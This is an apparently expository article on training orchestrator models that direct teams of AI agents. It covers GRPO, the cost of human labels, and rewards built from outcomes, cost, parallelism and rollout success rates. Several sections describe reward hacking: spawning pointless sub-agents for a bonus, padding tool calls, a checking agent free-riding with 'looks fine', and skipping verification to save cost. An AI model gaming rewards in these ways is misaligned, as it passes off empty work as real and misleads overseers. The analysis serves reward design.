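# Automatic judges and self-supervised rewards for training AI orchestrators

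## What an orchestrator decides and why human labels are scarce

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and letting it act over many turns. Some tasks are too long or too varied for one agent, so developers build teams of agents to handle them. An orchestrator is the model that manages such a team. It splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents or tools, combines their results, and ends the work. The agents that carry out the parts are called sub-agents, and they may well be copies of the same model with different instructions.

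An orchestrator can work from written instructions alone, but developers can improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For chat assistants, the scores were based on people's comparisons of pairs of fairly short answers. An orchestrator's attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens across several agents, and few people are both able and willing to read that carefully. Developers therefore use scores that a program or another model produces automatically. How well such a score can replace a person's judgment depends on what it measures and how much it still relies on human work.

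### One question and three sub-agents

Suppose an orchestrator is asked whether cities that lowered their speed limit to 30 km/h had fewer road deaths over the next five years, and by how much. It has three sub-agents: a search agent that finds studies and official statistics, a coding agent that writes and runs programs on the numbers, and a checking agent that compares a draft with its sources.

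*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys ways to train agent teams. Zhang divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions and asks what signal would train each one.

The orchestrator must decide whether to spawn a sub-agent at all. For the speed-limit question, it could instead answer from memory or run one search itself. The ideal signal is the difference between the result with the sub-agent and the result without it, but a finished run contains only one of these results.

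The orchestrator must also decide which agent to delegate to. Suppose the search agent returns a table of deaths by city and year, with gaps. The search agent could look for the missing years, or the coding agent could estimate them. The useful signal here is which agent would have produced the better outcome from that point on.

An orchestrator also decides how to communicate. "Find road deaths for these cities" is a worse brief than one that specifies deaths within thirty days of a crash, for five years on either side of the change, with a source for every figure. To train this decision, one would want to know what a particular message contributed to the final result. Zhang found only one method that estimates this by comparing the result with what would have happened if the message had been different.

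Sub-agents' results do not always fit together, so the orchestrator has to decide how to combine them. If two sources give different figures for a city, it can pick one, average them, or report both. The final result is a slow and indirect signal of whether it chose well. A quicker substitute is to test whether the combined text contains the fact that the next step needs.

The orchestrator's last decision is when to stop. Suppose the checking agent has passed the draft but raised a doubt about one city. Another round might settle the doubt or just waste money, so the natural signal is the expected gain from one more step weighed against its cost. In a collection of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that trains this decision explicitly. The systems stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check confirmed the answer. The collection is not exhaustive, so the gap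 may be smaller than it looks, but it is still strange, given that every run has to stop somehow.

### How a score changes the orchestrator

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action in each situation. For the orchestrator, the situation is the conversation so far and an action is a piece of text, such as a brief to the search agent. One complete attempt at the speed-limit question, including everything the sub-agents do, is a rollout. An orchestration trace records the rollout as a set of linked events (spawning, delegating, messages, tool calls, combining, stopping). Developers freeze the sub-agents and train only the orchestrator in the most common arrangement that Zhang describes, which also takes the fewest resources.

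An outcome reward is a single score for the final result, such as 1 if the reported change in road deaths matches an accepted figure and 0 if it does not. A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, such as the brief to the search agent. An outcome reward alone does not identify which of the orchestrator's many decisions produced the result. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

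Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training method that mostly sidesteps the problem. The orchestrator attempts the same question several times, and each rollout receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that rollout's text in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as pulling the model towards its own successful attempts at a question and away from the rest. Standard GRPO also limits the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference model.

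If one of eight rollouts of the speed-limit question gets the right answer, the average reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation, which divides by eight rather than seven, is about 0.3307. The success gets (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.3307, or about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If six of the eight succeed, each success gets only about 0.58 and each failure gets about −1.73.

| Successes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
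|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

Lambert's sample code calls a library function that divides by seven by default, which changes the figures 2.65 and 0.58 to about 2.47 and 0.54.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a contrast between the successes and the failures. For the same contrast, the update is therefore largest when the group splits evenly, not when only one rollout succeeds. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, there is no contrast and no update. Bay and Yearick find that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000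 mathematics problems with measured success rates.

That figure comes from single models doing mathematics. The share for an orchestrator will depend on how hard its tasks are, but the same arithmetic applies. If the orchestrator gets a question right 5% of the time, about two in three groups will contain no success. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a question needs 69 rollouts to come within 5% of the update that a very large group would give, while a question it gets right half the time needs 11.

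*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows a further distortion on hard questions. Among groups with both successes and failures, the advantage of a correct answer to a hard question is on average too small, at least before division by the standard deviation. The paper traces this to the groups that drop out. At a true success rate of 5%, the groups of eight that contain any success have an average reward of about 0.15 instead of 0.05, so the reward for a correct answer exceeds the group average by less than it should.

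More rollouts are a costly remedy for an orchestrator, though a cheap one when an attempt is a page of algebra. Zhang gives a rough formula for the cost of one rollout, which is the total cost of the sub-agents plus the orchestrator's own cost. Each sub-agent's cost is its tokens times the price per token, plus its tool calls times the cost per call. The orchestrator's cost grows with the number of sub-agents and the number of events in the trace.

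Suppose the search agent uses 60,000 tokens and 20 tool calls, the coding agent 30,000 and 8, and the checking agent 25,000 and 6. Together they use 115,000 tokens and 34 calls, not counting the orchestrator's own output. A GRPO group of eight attempts at one question would then use 920,000 tokens and 272 calls. These totals can be used to estimate the bill but not the waiting time, which depends on the slowest sub-agent. Teams can also be much larger than three sub-agents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports up to 300 for its Kimi K2.6 swarm.

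### Why people cannot label enough decisions

GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the orchestrator sent a vague brief, wasted two calls and still reached the right figure, training makes all of that text more probable. Correct decisions are likewise penalized when a rollout fails. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that one wrong tool call at the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The obvious remedy is to have people read the traces and say which decisions were good. A person's verdict on an output or a step is called a human label, and labels on steps would supply the process rewards that GRPO lacks here.

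The first obstacle is the length of agent runs, which commonly span 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, according to Zhang's credit-assignment survey. For *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent traces with errors marked, annotators needed 30 minutes for a first pass over a trace from GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, and 40 minutes for one from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Four rounds of verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. At 110 minutes per trace, labeling one GRPO group of eight rollouts would take nearly fifteen hours, and training uses thousands of groups.

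Besides reading the traces, the annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) had to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure. If an agent had used a browser, they had to visit the websites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on a collection that, by a later count, holds 184 traces. They still disagreed on some cases and had to discuss them.

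Experts disagree even with the written record in front of them, partly because of what they have to judge. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark of failures in agent teams, three experts had to mark the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. They had to consider both the step and everything the other agents might have done afterwards. If the search agent returns injuries instead of deaths for one city, for example, failure is inevitable only if neither the coding agent nor the checking agent would have noticed.

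*Repair or Resample?* (2026) shows how difficult it is to label failures. Three annotators independently labelled each of 536 failures, and a fourth reviewed the trace and all three answers before choosing a final label. The final label matched all three annotators' labels in 34.89% of cases and none of them in 18.66%. Labels counted as matching only if they agreed on every error category, the main category and the exact location, so looser scoring would no doubt show more agreement. But the fourth annotator also removed 16 assignments of one error category even though all three had agreed on them, so a majority vote would have kept them.

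In *TRAIL*, reviewers changed only 5 to 6% of the units they checked, which its annotation report describes as a sign of high agreement. This is compatible with the earlier result because the reviewers were checking existing labels, many of which concerned local faults, such as a false statement or a badly chosen query. Confirming that a step contains an error is easier than establishing that the error caused the run to fail.

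Judging decisions only by the final result would miss some mistakes, because a team can succeed despite them. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested agent teams running on five different language models in escape-room tasks. The tasks were built from small parts with known answers, so a program could mark every action right or wrong. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the team still solved. Four of the five models sometimes chose the wrong puzzle to attempt next, which is the error most like an orchestrator's own. Every one of those mistakes occurred in a solved puzzle, though the room as a whole could still fail. Errors in early observations often surfaced much later, as wrong calculations or wrong final updates by other agents.

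Zhang's credit-assignment survey proves that a text log may not show even whether an action helped or harmed, however long someone studies it. To apply the proof to the running example, suppose the surrounding software turns on the checking agent only when server load is low, which is half the time, and never records the load. Suppose also that every logged run succeeds. In one possible world, the low-load runs would have failed without the checking agent, and using it at high load would have done no harm. In another, the low-load runs would have succeeded without it, and at high load it would have timed out and ruined the run. Both worlds produce the same logs, but the checking agent raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 50 points in the second.

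An experiment can avoid this problem by restoring the exact state before the decision, taking each branch in turn, and comparing the results. Zhang shows that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate as long as everything after the decision follows the same rules in both branches. But it requires new rollouts, at the prices above, and some environments cannot return to an earlier state. Spawning decisions have the same problem, because a log of runs in which the orchestrator started a coding agent contains no run from the same point in which it did not.

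Finally, as training changes the orchestrator, it makes different mistakes. The evidence for this is indirect, because Ma and colleagues compare different models rather than successive versions of one, but the differences are large. DeepSeek-R1 carried out 46.2% of its clue observations correctly, while the other four models all managed over 97%. It also chose the right puzzle every time, while GPT-5.4 did so in 65.6% of cases. Labels on old traces stay accurate but cover less and less of what the current policy gets wrong, and new labels cost as much as the old ones did.

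### Stretching a judgment over many rollouts

When people can judge only a few outputs, a developer can use their judgments to train a reward model, which learns to predict how good an output is and can then score any number of new ones. Reward models usually learn from pairs. For example, a person reads two reports on the speed-limit question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each report a single number, r, and training adjusts the model so that the preferred reports tend to score higher.

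The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert sets out as follows. The probability that the winning report beats the losing one is

P(win) = sigmoid(r_win − r_lose), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point raises it to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 to about 0.95. Training minimises the loss −log P(win), summed or averaged over all the pairs. If the model scores the winner 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31 and the correction is mild. If it scores the winner 1 point lower, the probability falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and the correction is much stronger.

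Only the difference between scores matters, because adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 4 therefore predicts only that people will probably prefer this report to one with a lower score, not that the report is correct or good enough to publish. This is less of a problem for GRPO, which subtracts the group average from each score anyway.

Other reward models need different labels. According to Lambert, an outcome reward model learns from separate outputs labeled correct or incorrect, and needs no pairs. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert notes that these labels reflect whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the run is on the right path. This distinction matters for an orchestrator because it can write a clear, accurate and complete brief for the coding agent when the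 question called for another search instead.

A reward model scores each new rollout in place of a person, but it still relies on human judgments. It applies those judgments to outputs that nobody has examined, where its predictions may be wrong. Training may then reward the policy for exploiting these errors, which is known as reward hacking.

### What "no human labels" can leave in

A claim that a method trains agents without human labels is therefore less informative than it sounds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judgments that people make on each output, evaluators that reuse such judgments, and answers or tests that come with a task. For an orchestrator, it helps to ask specifically about three kinds of human input.

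A step label is a verdict on one decision, such as that a brief left out the years or that a call to the coding agent came too early. The labeling work grows with the number of rollouts and the length of each one. An outcome label is a verdict on a final result, given either as a mark for one report or as a choice between two. The labeler may read the report and skip the trace, so the work grows only with the number of rollouts. A person writes a reference answer for the question before the orchestrator makes any attempt, so the same answer can be used for all eight rollouts in a group and for the next version of the policy.

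This explains why so much automatic training relies on reference answers, and why descriptions of it easily mislead. A program can compare the orchestrator's figure with a stored one without a person reading anything. It can produce a million right-or-wrong verdicts, which a developer can use to train an outcome reward model without any human outcome labels. But those verdicts still depend on work that someone did earlier, once per question. Likewise, a reward model trained on people's choices can score rollouts for months after annotation ends. Yang and colleagues describe this as a transfer of human judgments into a reusable evaluator, which seems accurate.

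The savings are available only where the human input exists. A school mathematics problem comes with its answer, but the speed-limit question has one only if somebody has already gathered the figures for those cities and analyzed them, in which case there is less reason to ask the orchestrator.

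## Rewards from task outcomes and measurements of the run

If a task has a stored answer or some other fixed test, a program can score an orchestrator's rollouts without a person or a trained model judging them. The program can also measure the run's cost, how long it took, and how many sub-agents finished their work. These signals are easy to compute, but each covers only part of what the developer wants, and adding several together creates new ways to score well.

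### What a program can check

The simplest outcome reward compares the final answer with a reference answer, which someone has to supply. If the reference answer to the speed-limit question is a 23% fall in deaths, a plain text comparison accepts "23%" and rejects "just under a quarter". A developer can convert numbers to a standard form first, accept a range, or have a language model make the comparison. A language model handles varied wording better but sometimes accepts wrong answers.

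Where a task changes something, a program can inspect the change and ignore the orchestrator's account of it. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a benchmark of models acting as orchestrators, built a task in which a team downloads files from a simulated website full of drafts, duplicates and outdated versions. A hidden list holds the correct files, about 11 per task. A file counts only if it is in the expected folder and its checksum, a short code computed from its contents, matches. The score is

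F1 = 2 × correct files ÷ (2 × correct files + extra files + missing files)

A team that finds 10 of 11 files scores about 0.95. If it also downloads five wrong ones, it scores 0.77, so downloading every file is a poor strategy. In another of the benchmark's tasks, a treasure hunt, teams score for the chests they bring back to base and get nothing for opening them. A reward for opening chests would be easier to earn, but it could train a policy to open them and leave them behind.

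Software tests work similarly. A developer can run the coding agent's program on a small table whose correct result is known, though a program that passes may still mishandle a city with missing years of data. Formal checkers are stricter because they prove that a result satisfies a precise specification, but they cannot check whether the specification describes what anyone wanted.

| Signal | What the program computes | Human input that remains |
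|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Whether the final answer matches | An answer to each question and a rule for matching |
| Tests | Whether code or a final state passes | The tests, or the correct final state |
| Formal check | Whether a result satisfies a specification | The specification |
| Valid format | Whether other software can read the output | The format rules |
| Cost | Tokens and calls multiplied by their prices | A decision on how much cost matters |
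| Latency | Time from start to finish | A decision on how much time matters |
| Completion | Share of sub-tasks that finish | A definition of "finished" |

Language models can write many of these inputs too, which removes human work without removing the risk that the input is wrong.

### ToolOrchestra's reward, term by term

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) combined most of these signals to train a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, as an orchestrator. The orchestrator can call search tools, a code interpreter and other models, including the much stronger GPT-5.

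The outcome term is 1 if the rollout solves the task and 0 if it does not. GPT-5 compares answers such as names or dates with the reference. To solve a task from ToolScale, a set of synthetic tasks, the orchestrator must leave the database in the same state as the reference tool calls would, mention certain required information, and operate on every database entry that the reference calls operated on.

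A language model generated the databases, tools, tasks and reference calls for ten domains, and another made the tasks harder, so people wrote very little of this material. Su and colleagues discarded a task if its reference calls produced an error, if models failed it in all eight attempts, or if it needed no action. The eight-attempt rule gives some protection against a wrong reference solution because at least one attempt has to agree with it, but models attempting the task can make the same mistake as the reference solution.

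The two efficiency terms are the negatives of the run's monetary cost and duration. Su and colleagues convert token counts into money at commercial prices, which puts free and paid models on one scale.

The preference term counts the calls to each tool and gives each count a weight between 0 and 1. A user worried about privacy, for instance, might put a high weight on searching local files. One model wrote preference statements with matching weights and a second checked that they were consistent, with no actual users involved.

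The algorithm rescales each measurement within the group of rollouts so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A rollout's reward is the weighted sum of its rescaled measurements, or 0 if the rollout fails the task.

Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost and time 0.5 each, and has no preference among tools. Three rollouts of the speed-limit question might then look like this:

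| Rollout | Correct | Cost | Time | Weighted sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | $0.10 | 4 min | 1.775 | 1.775 |
| B | yes | $0.30 | 10 min | 1 | 1 |
| C | no | $0.05 | 2 min | 1 | 0 |

With the weighted sum alone, a quick wrong answer would get the same reward as a slow right one. Giving failed rollouts a reward of zero means that saving money only helps a rollout that is also correct.

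In GRPO, the extra terms also help when all eight rollouts succeed, because differences in cost can produce an update. A group in which all eight fail still contributes nothing to the update. Su and colleagues leave out groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1, along with outputs that break the tool-call format or contain no valid answer. They give no separate reward for correct format.

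They tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, on FRAMES, which tests factual research, and on τ²-Bench, which tests tool calls. Cost and time are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES.

| Orchestrator | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
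| GPT-5, tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Trained orchestrator, tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The comparison with Qwen3-8B is more informative about the reward than the comparison with GPT-5, which Su and colleagues stress, because Qwen3-8B is the same model before training, with the same tools. Training raised its scores by 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. Before training, it delegated a large share of the work to GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the orchestrator, it mostly called the smaller GPT-5-mini and did worse than it did with basic tools alone.

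The comparison tests the whole reward, so it does not show how much the cost or preference term contributed. The lead over GPT-5 on τ²-Bench is also uncertain, because OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5 and Su and colleagues could only reproduce 77.7. The orchestrator's HLE score fell to 22.0 and its cost rose to 34.8 cents when it used a pool of models that it had not been trained with. Every other orchestrator's HLE score fell as well, and this one remained the best, so the weaker pool probably explains much of the drop.

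Two other systems, the Conductor and MAS-Orchestra, learn mainly from whether the final answer is correct. The Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes instructions for larger models and decides which of them see one another's work. MAS-Orchestra writes out a whole team before any sub-agent starts. Planning the team all at once spreads credit for the outcome over less text, but the orchestrator then cannot change its plan if the search agent finds nothing.

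### Using a verifier to choose examples

An outcome check can also select runs for an orchestrator to imitate, without reinforcement learning. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training the Orchestrator* for a system that turns a written request into a plan. The system first translates the request into PDDL, a formal language for specifying objects, possible actions and a goal. A planning program then searches for a plan, and a validator checks that the plan reaches the goal. If something fails, the orchestrator picks one of 21 agents to make a repair, such as removing an invented action, and the system tries again, up to ten times.

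To collect examples, Mangannavar and colleagues had GPT-5-mini act as the orchestrator on problems from 11 domains and kept only the runs that ended in a valid plan. They turned about 200 accepted runs into about 5,000 by rewording the requests and renaming the objects. A language-model judge then removed runs with incoherent steps or poor plans, which left about 2,000. These yielded 12,000 to 15,000 pairs, each consisting of a situation and the agent GPT-5-mini chose in it.

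A model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict the choice. For each pair, the training loss is

loss = −log P(chosen agent | situation)

The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the teacher's choice, and it does not include the validator's verdict. Three fixed rules handle the obvious cases (an empty draft, a syntax error and a plan that is already valid), which make up roughly a third of all decisions.

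On PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, the trained orchestrator reached a valid plan 94.9% of the time, compared with 91.6% for GPT-5-mini and 97.8% for Gemini 3 Flash in the same role. On Natural Plan, which covers meetings, calendars and trips, the figures were 88.8%, 51.5% and 91.7%. Orchestration cost $0.004 per task, compared with $0.18 or more for GPT-5-mini. When Mangannavar and colleagues withheld four domains from training, the success rates on those domains stayed within about 8 percentage points of the usual rates.

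The student scored 37 points higher than its teacher on Natural Plan. This may be because it was trained only on the teacher's successes, or because the fixed rules prevented some mistakes.

Mangannavar and colleagues overstate their case when they describe every accepted run as a sequence of "demonstrably correct" decisions, because the validator certifies only the final plan. If the teacher called a useless agent at the second step and recovered at the fourth, both choices can become examples to imitate unless the judge removes the run. The method therefore still depends on a language model's opinion of the intermediate steps, even though they present it as having the guarantees of a formal verifier.

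A more serious gap is that the validator tests the plan against a PDDL description that the system wrote itself. If that description omits the rule that nobody can attend two meetings at once, the validator will accept a plan that double-books someone. The success rates come from the same validator, so they would not reveal such an error.

### Kimi K2.5 and the bonus for creating sub-agents

Moonshot AI wanted an orchestrator that divides work among agents running at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report on the model, gives the reward as

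r = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

The term r_perf scores the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it when the sub-agents complete their assigned sub-tasks. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on these two extra terms. Moonshot froze the sub-agents and updated only the orchestrator.

Without r_parallel, training can end in what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything with a single agent. This happens easily because an orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide work often does it badly and scores lower than it would alone, so training discourages it from trying. Once every rollout in a group uses one agent, the group contains no evidence that several would do better.

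The bonus can lead to the opposite fault, where an orchestrator spawns many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and treats it as reward hacking. The r_finish reward for completed sub-tasks counters this, because sub-tasks that make no sense are less likely to be completed. It is only a partial defence, since an orchestrator could ask ten sub-agents to repeat the name of a city and all ten would finish.

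Both weights fall to zero during training, and an example shows why they have to. Suppose all eight rollouts of a question are correct, four of them spawned sub-agents, and spawning earns an r_parallel of 1, with λ₁ at 0.2 and r_finish ignored. K2.5's training method subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, so the four that spawned get +0.1 and the others get −0.1. The orchestrator learns to spawn on this question even though spawning didn't improve the results. If r_perf is a graded score, a bonus of 0.2 can even lift a worse report above a better one. When λ₁ has fallen to 0.02, the difference between rollouts that spawned and those that didn't is a tenth as large, and at zero only the result affects the reward.

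The gradual decline works because K2.5's method, unlike standard GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. In this example, standard GRPO would give +1 and −1 for any weight above zero. If a developer copied the reward into standard GRPO, the bonus would keep its full effect on such questions until its weight reached zero.

The training tasks then have to keep the orchestrator from going back to a single agent. Moonshot built the training set around tasks that a single agent struggles to complete within its limit on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large pile of documents. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, but r_perf alone favours parallel work on these tasks.

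Moonshot also changed how it counts steps. Each stage of a run consists of an action by the orchestrator and, if it launched sub-agents, their parallel work:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to divide 20 searches among three agents, the stage has 15 critical steps when the split is 14, 4 and 2, but only 8 when it is 7, 7 and 6. Because Moonshot limits critical steps and not total steps, an even split leaves room for more work. Adding a fourth agent that runs one pointless search leaves the count at 8, so the limit neither rewards nor discourages it. Only a penalty for spending money or tokens would discourage it.

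The trained swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, against 60.6% for K2.5 working alone. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts, it scored 79.0% against 72.7%, and it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of having more agents. The single agent's BrowseComp score also rose to 74.9% when Moonshot let it discard old material as its working memory filled up, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5.

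Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the version after K2.5, lists the same three factors: quality of the result, parallelism and completion of sub-tasks. The exact formula comes from K2.5, and Moonshot may have changed it for *Kimi K3*, which it presented in July 2026.

### Running at once and saving time

Zhang lists parallelism speedup among the things that orchestration rewards target. K2.5's r_parallel instead rewards the creation of sub-agents, which does not always make a run faster.

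Gao and colleagues measured the difference in ten models that acted as orchestrators from written instructions, without training for the purpose. Their benchmark has 400 tasks of eight kinds. They used two measures:

parallelism rate = average number of sub-agents running while at least one is running

parallelism gain = (total time of all model calls + total time of all tool calls) ÷ elapsed time

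Suppose the orchestrator launches the search, coding and checking agents together, and all three stay open for ten minutes. The search agent works for eight minutes while the others wait for its table. The coding agent then works for one minute, and the checking agent works for the last minute. The rate is 3, but if the orchestrator's own time is negligible, the gain is only (8 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 1, which means that launching the agents together saved no time.

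Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of the ten models, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. K2.5's average accuracy was 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4, and was lower than that of most of the other models. This is a poor result for a model trained to direct a swarm, although the conditions were unfamiliar because the orchestrator could not use tools itself and its sub-agents were models from other companies.

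The gain could also be gamed if it replaced r_parallel. If three agents each run the same ten-minute search at the same time, the model and tool calls add up to 30 minutes and the gain is 3, even though a single agent would have finished in the same ten minutes. Measuring time saved requires running a single agent on the same task and comparing the times at equal quality, as Moonshot did for WideSearch. During training, this would require extra rollouts.

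Comparisons also need to control for spending, since a team usually spends more than a single agent does. Gao and colleagues let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a swarm led by the same model. On writing long surveys, the extra budget raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, while the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm scored higher on three of the four tasks compared at equal spending, so at least some of its advantage came from how it organised the work.

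### Redundant calls and free-riding

GRPO reinforces everything in a successful rollout, so an outcome reward alone doesn't discourage unnecessary searches. A reward that increases with tool use encourages them.

ToolOrchestra's preference term has this weakness. If a user puts a weight of 1 on local search and 0 on cost and latency, the correct rollout with the most local searches gets the highest reward, even if half of those searches repeat earlier ones. Penalising each call guards against this, and ToolOrchestra does so through its cost and latency terms, as long as the user gives them some weight. The paper also cites OTC, an earlier method that penalises excessive tool calls while trying to preserve accuracy.

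Penalizing effort can train a model to do too little. Moonshot found that models trained under a rigid token budget often failed to use a larger one later and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one, a budget applies to problems that the model already solves often enough. A correct answer to one of these problems is rewarded only if it stays within the budget, which is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers. In the other phase, the model may use the full length. Toggle cut output length by 25 to 30% with little effect on scores.

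That experiment used a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking, rather than a team. An orchestrator under cost pressure can also economise by no longer calling the checking agent. Most drafts may pass the check anyway, so skipping it always saves money and only occasionally lets through an error, which is hard to trace back to the skipped check.

Shared rewards allow free-riding. If a developer trains all the agents in a team by giving each one the team's outcome reward, a checking agent that replies "looks fine" without opening any sources gets the same reward as the search agent that found every figure. Over many successful runs, training strengthens both behaviors.

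Moonshot froze the sub-agents, which prevents them from learning to free-ride because training treats their replies as part of the environment. *Kimi K2.5* also cites the difficulty of credit assignment as a reason for freezing them. But the orchestrator still receives credit for calling an idle checking agent whenever the run succeeds.

The more direct countermeasure is to give each agent its own credit. One method in Zhang's collection uses the Shapley value, which is the average change in the result when an agent joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. The method that compares alternative messages can also isolate one agent's contribution. If the estimates are accurate, an agent that contributes nothing receives no credit. These estimates require either new rollouts that branch off from the original or a model that predicts how a changed run would have ended.

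## Reward models trained on the system's own runs

A developer can restart the system many times from a chosen point, check the final results, and use the success rate as a label for the decision made there. The labels can serve directly as rewards, or a reward model can learn to predict them and then score new decisions without further runs.

### Counting successes from a step

The approach grew out of work on single models solving mathematics problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a solution step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a language model called the completer finishes the solution N times from that step, and a program compares each final answer with the reference answer. The step gets either a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation is correct and 0 otherwise, or a soft label, which is the share that are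 correct. A process reward model then learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions in this way, with eight continuations from each step. Training the model Mistral-7B on the resulting step rewards raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. A reward model that scored only complete solutions raised it to 81.8%.

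The same counting works in principle for an orchestrator. Suppose the orchestrator working on the speed-limit question asks the coding agent to estimate the missing years. A developer restores the state from just before this delegation and lets the system finish eight times, and six runs succeed. From the state just after the delegation, two of eight runs succeed.

estimated effect = 2/8 − 6/8 = −0.5

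In the runs from the earlier point, the orchestrator chooses again and may sometimes choose the same delegation. The −0.5 therefore compares this delegation with the orchestrator's usual mix of choices in that situation, not with any particular alternative.

*Math-Shepherd* does not subtract the earlier success rate. Its soft label for this delegation would be 0.25, and its hard label would be 1, since two runs recovered. Hard labels can therefore mark a decision as good even when it cuts the success rate from 75% to 25%.

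Eight runs also leave a lot to luck. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the estimated effect is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 8 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.22

A rough 95% range runs from −0.92 to −0.08, so the delegation probably did harm, but the size of the harm is very uncertain. Smaller effects take far more runs to measure. To measure a fall from 0.75 to 0.65 with a standard error of 0.05, a developer would need 166 continuations from each point. If each continuation uses half the tokens of a complete run, even the 16 in the example use as many tokens as a GRPO group of eight complete runs, and they label only one decision.

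Extra continuations can make hard labels less accurate. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations per step, and less often with more. They suspect false positives, which become more likely as continuations are added. If a faulty step still leads to the right answer 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds, and the step is therefore labelled correct, is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight.

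### Tree search over a team's messages

*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of label to teams of agents. Its main experiments fix the roles, turn order and permitted connections between agents in advance. A step is one agent's message together with its recipient. The evidence therefore concerns messages within a given team, and provides little basis for judging whether an orchestrator should have assembled that team.

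Instead of running the same number of continuations from every step, Yazdani and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising branches. At each turn, the acting agent proposes several messages. The search follows one of them, and further messages after it, until the team gives an answer. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the search adds this reward to the record of every message on the path. The value of a message is the average:

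Q = total reward ÷ number of visits

A message with six successes in eight visits has a Q of +0.5, and one with two successes has −0.5. On later passes, the search picks the message with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln(1 + visits to all the alternatives) ÷ (1 + visits to this message))

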